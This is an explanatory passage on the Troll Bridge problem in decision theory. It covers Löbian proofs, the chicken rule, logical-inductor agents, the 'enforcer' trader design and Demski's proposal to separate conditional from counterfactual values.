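Demski objects to the reasoning behind the agent's choice. The agent is certain that the bridge would fall, and it treats a decision to cross as a sign that its reasoning has broken down. He does not object to the choice itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own logic consistent. One commenter pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski replied that the troll can destroy the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default.

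The argument has the same form as the one for FairBot, where a proof that the FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate. Here, if there is a proof that crossing is disastrous, the agent would cross only through a malfunction, and the troll makes such a crossing disastrous. Both conclusions are correct because of how the agents respond to proofs of them, but in this case the agent gives up a payoff of 10.

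### Why probabilities do not help the agent cross

If an agent that weighs risks gives its logic a one in a thousand chance of being inconsistent, crossing appears to be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But such an agent needs a rule for actions of probability 0, because their conditional expected utilities are undefined. It also risks a spurious proof. Once it has proved that it will not take an action, it can prove that the action would lead to any result, because the "if" part is false.

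The usual safeguard is the chicken rule, which requires an agent to take any action that has probability 0. An agent that follows this rule cannot prove that it will avoid an action unless its logic is inconsistent. The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose T proves X. If crossing has positive probability, its conditional expected utility is −10, so the agent prefers to stay. If the agent does cross, it must be because of the chicken rule, and the troll destroys the bridge. So T again proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, proves X.

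This argument applies Löb's original theorem to T, so the failure of the probabilistic version does not block it. Every theorem of T has probability 1, so the argument's conclusion does too. Even if the explosion had a utility of −0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross, because it would be certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

A logical inductor reaches the same conclusion, but more slowly. Suppose an agent faces the bridge every day, uses an inductor to estimate utilities and occasionally explores by acting at random. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Let Xₙ be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, the bridge falls".

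1. Suppose the deductive process reports a proof of Xₙ before day n.
2. Traders buy Xₙ until it costs nearly $1, so the expected utility of crossing falls below that of staying.
3. The agent then crosses only if it is exploring, in which case the troll destroys the bridge. So Xₙ is true.

Xₙ is therefore true if it has a short enough proof. The agent has to find the proof in time, so the argument needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem such as Critch's. Demski omits the detailed proof for inductors but describes the result. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop for good when it finds the Löbian proof. A learner that does no logical reasoning and starts out optimistic would keep crossing.

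Eisenstat's tiling theorem does not cover this problem, because it assumes that utility depends only on actions, whereas the result of crossing here depends on why the agent crosses.

### Designs that cross

The second step of the inductor's argument assumes that a proof quickly moves the price. *Passing Troll Bridge* examines whether it does. In one variant of logical induction, the price jumps to $1 as soon as a proof appears, and the agent probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard algorithm seems to allow the same failure. It caps what each trader can lose in plausible worlds, but a trader that buys a proved sentence cannot lose in any of them. Such a trader can therefore buy an enormous number of shares and overwhelm the traders betting against it.

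The post therefore limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell, in proportion to its wealth, even after a proof. It also adds a wealthy trader called the enforcer. In this version of the problem, crossing safely is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. The enforcer starts buying shares that pay if crossing succeeds when their price falls below $0.51, and spends everything it has if the price falls to $0.505. This keeps the agent's estimate for crossing above 0.5, so it crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer tend to lose money, because they sell shares for about half a dollar that nearly always pay a dollar. The Löbian argument fails because it relies on the agent not crossing if there is a proof that the bridge will fall, and such a proof would no longer stop it.

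This design has several weaknesses:

- Some efficient traders can exploit the modified market, so it is not a logical inductor, although the post argues that it keeps all the properties proved in *Logical Induction*.
- The post does not prove that the opponents will never become as rich as the enforcer.
- It assumes that news of successful and failed crossings arrives without bias.
- Someone must already know that crossing is a good idea in order to install the right enforcer.

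The author calls the solution "horribly hacky", but it helped locate the step that a proof must include to affect the agent's choice.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects to any solution that loosens the link between proofs and beliefs. A bookmaker can profit from beliefs that lag behind proofs, so an agent that relied on this lag would make worse decisions as its beliefs improved. He wants an agent that becomes certain of everything it proves and still crosses the bridge.

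His proposal separates two values that the earlier agent treated as one. The *conditional* value of crossing is its expected utility given that the agent crosses. The *counterfactual* value is the agent's judgement of what would happen if it crossed, and the agent acts on it. Suppose both are 10. If T proved X, the conditional value would fall to −10, but the counterfactual value could remain 10. The agent would then cross for an ordinary reason, and the bridge would stand. T can therefore no longer derive □X → X, so the argument does not prove X, and the conditional value also stays at 10.

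The counterfactual and conditional values differ only in a situation that never arises. This matters because Demski also argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose two values differ in practice. Eisenstat at first favoured giving counterfactuals more freedom, but came to accept this argument. The agent therefore needs to learn to make the two values agree in the situations it meets, without a rule that forces them to agree when it imagines having proved X. Demski had not constructed such an agent when he made the proposal.
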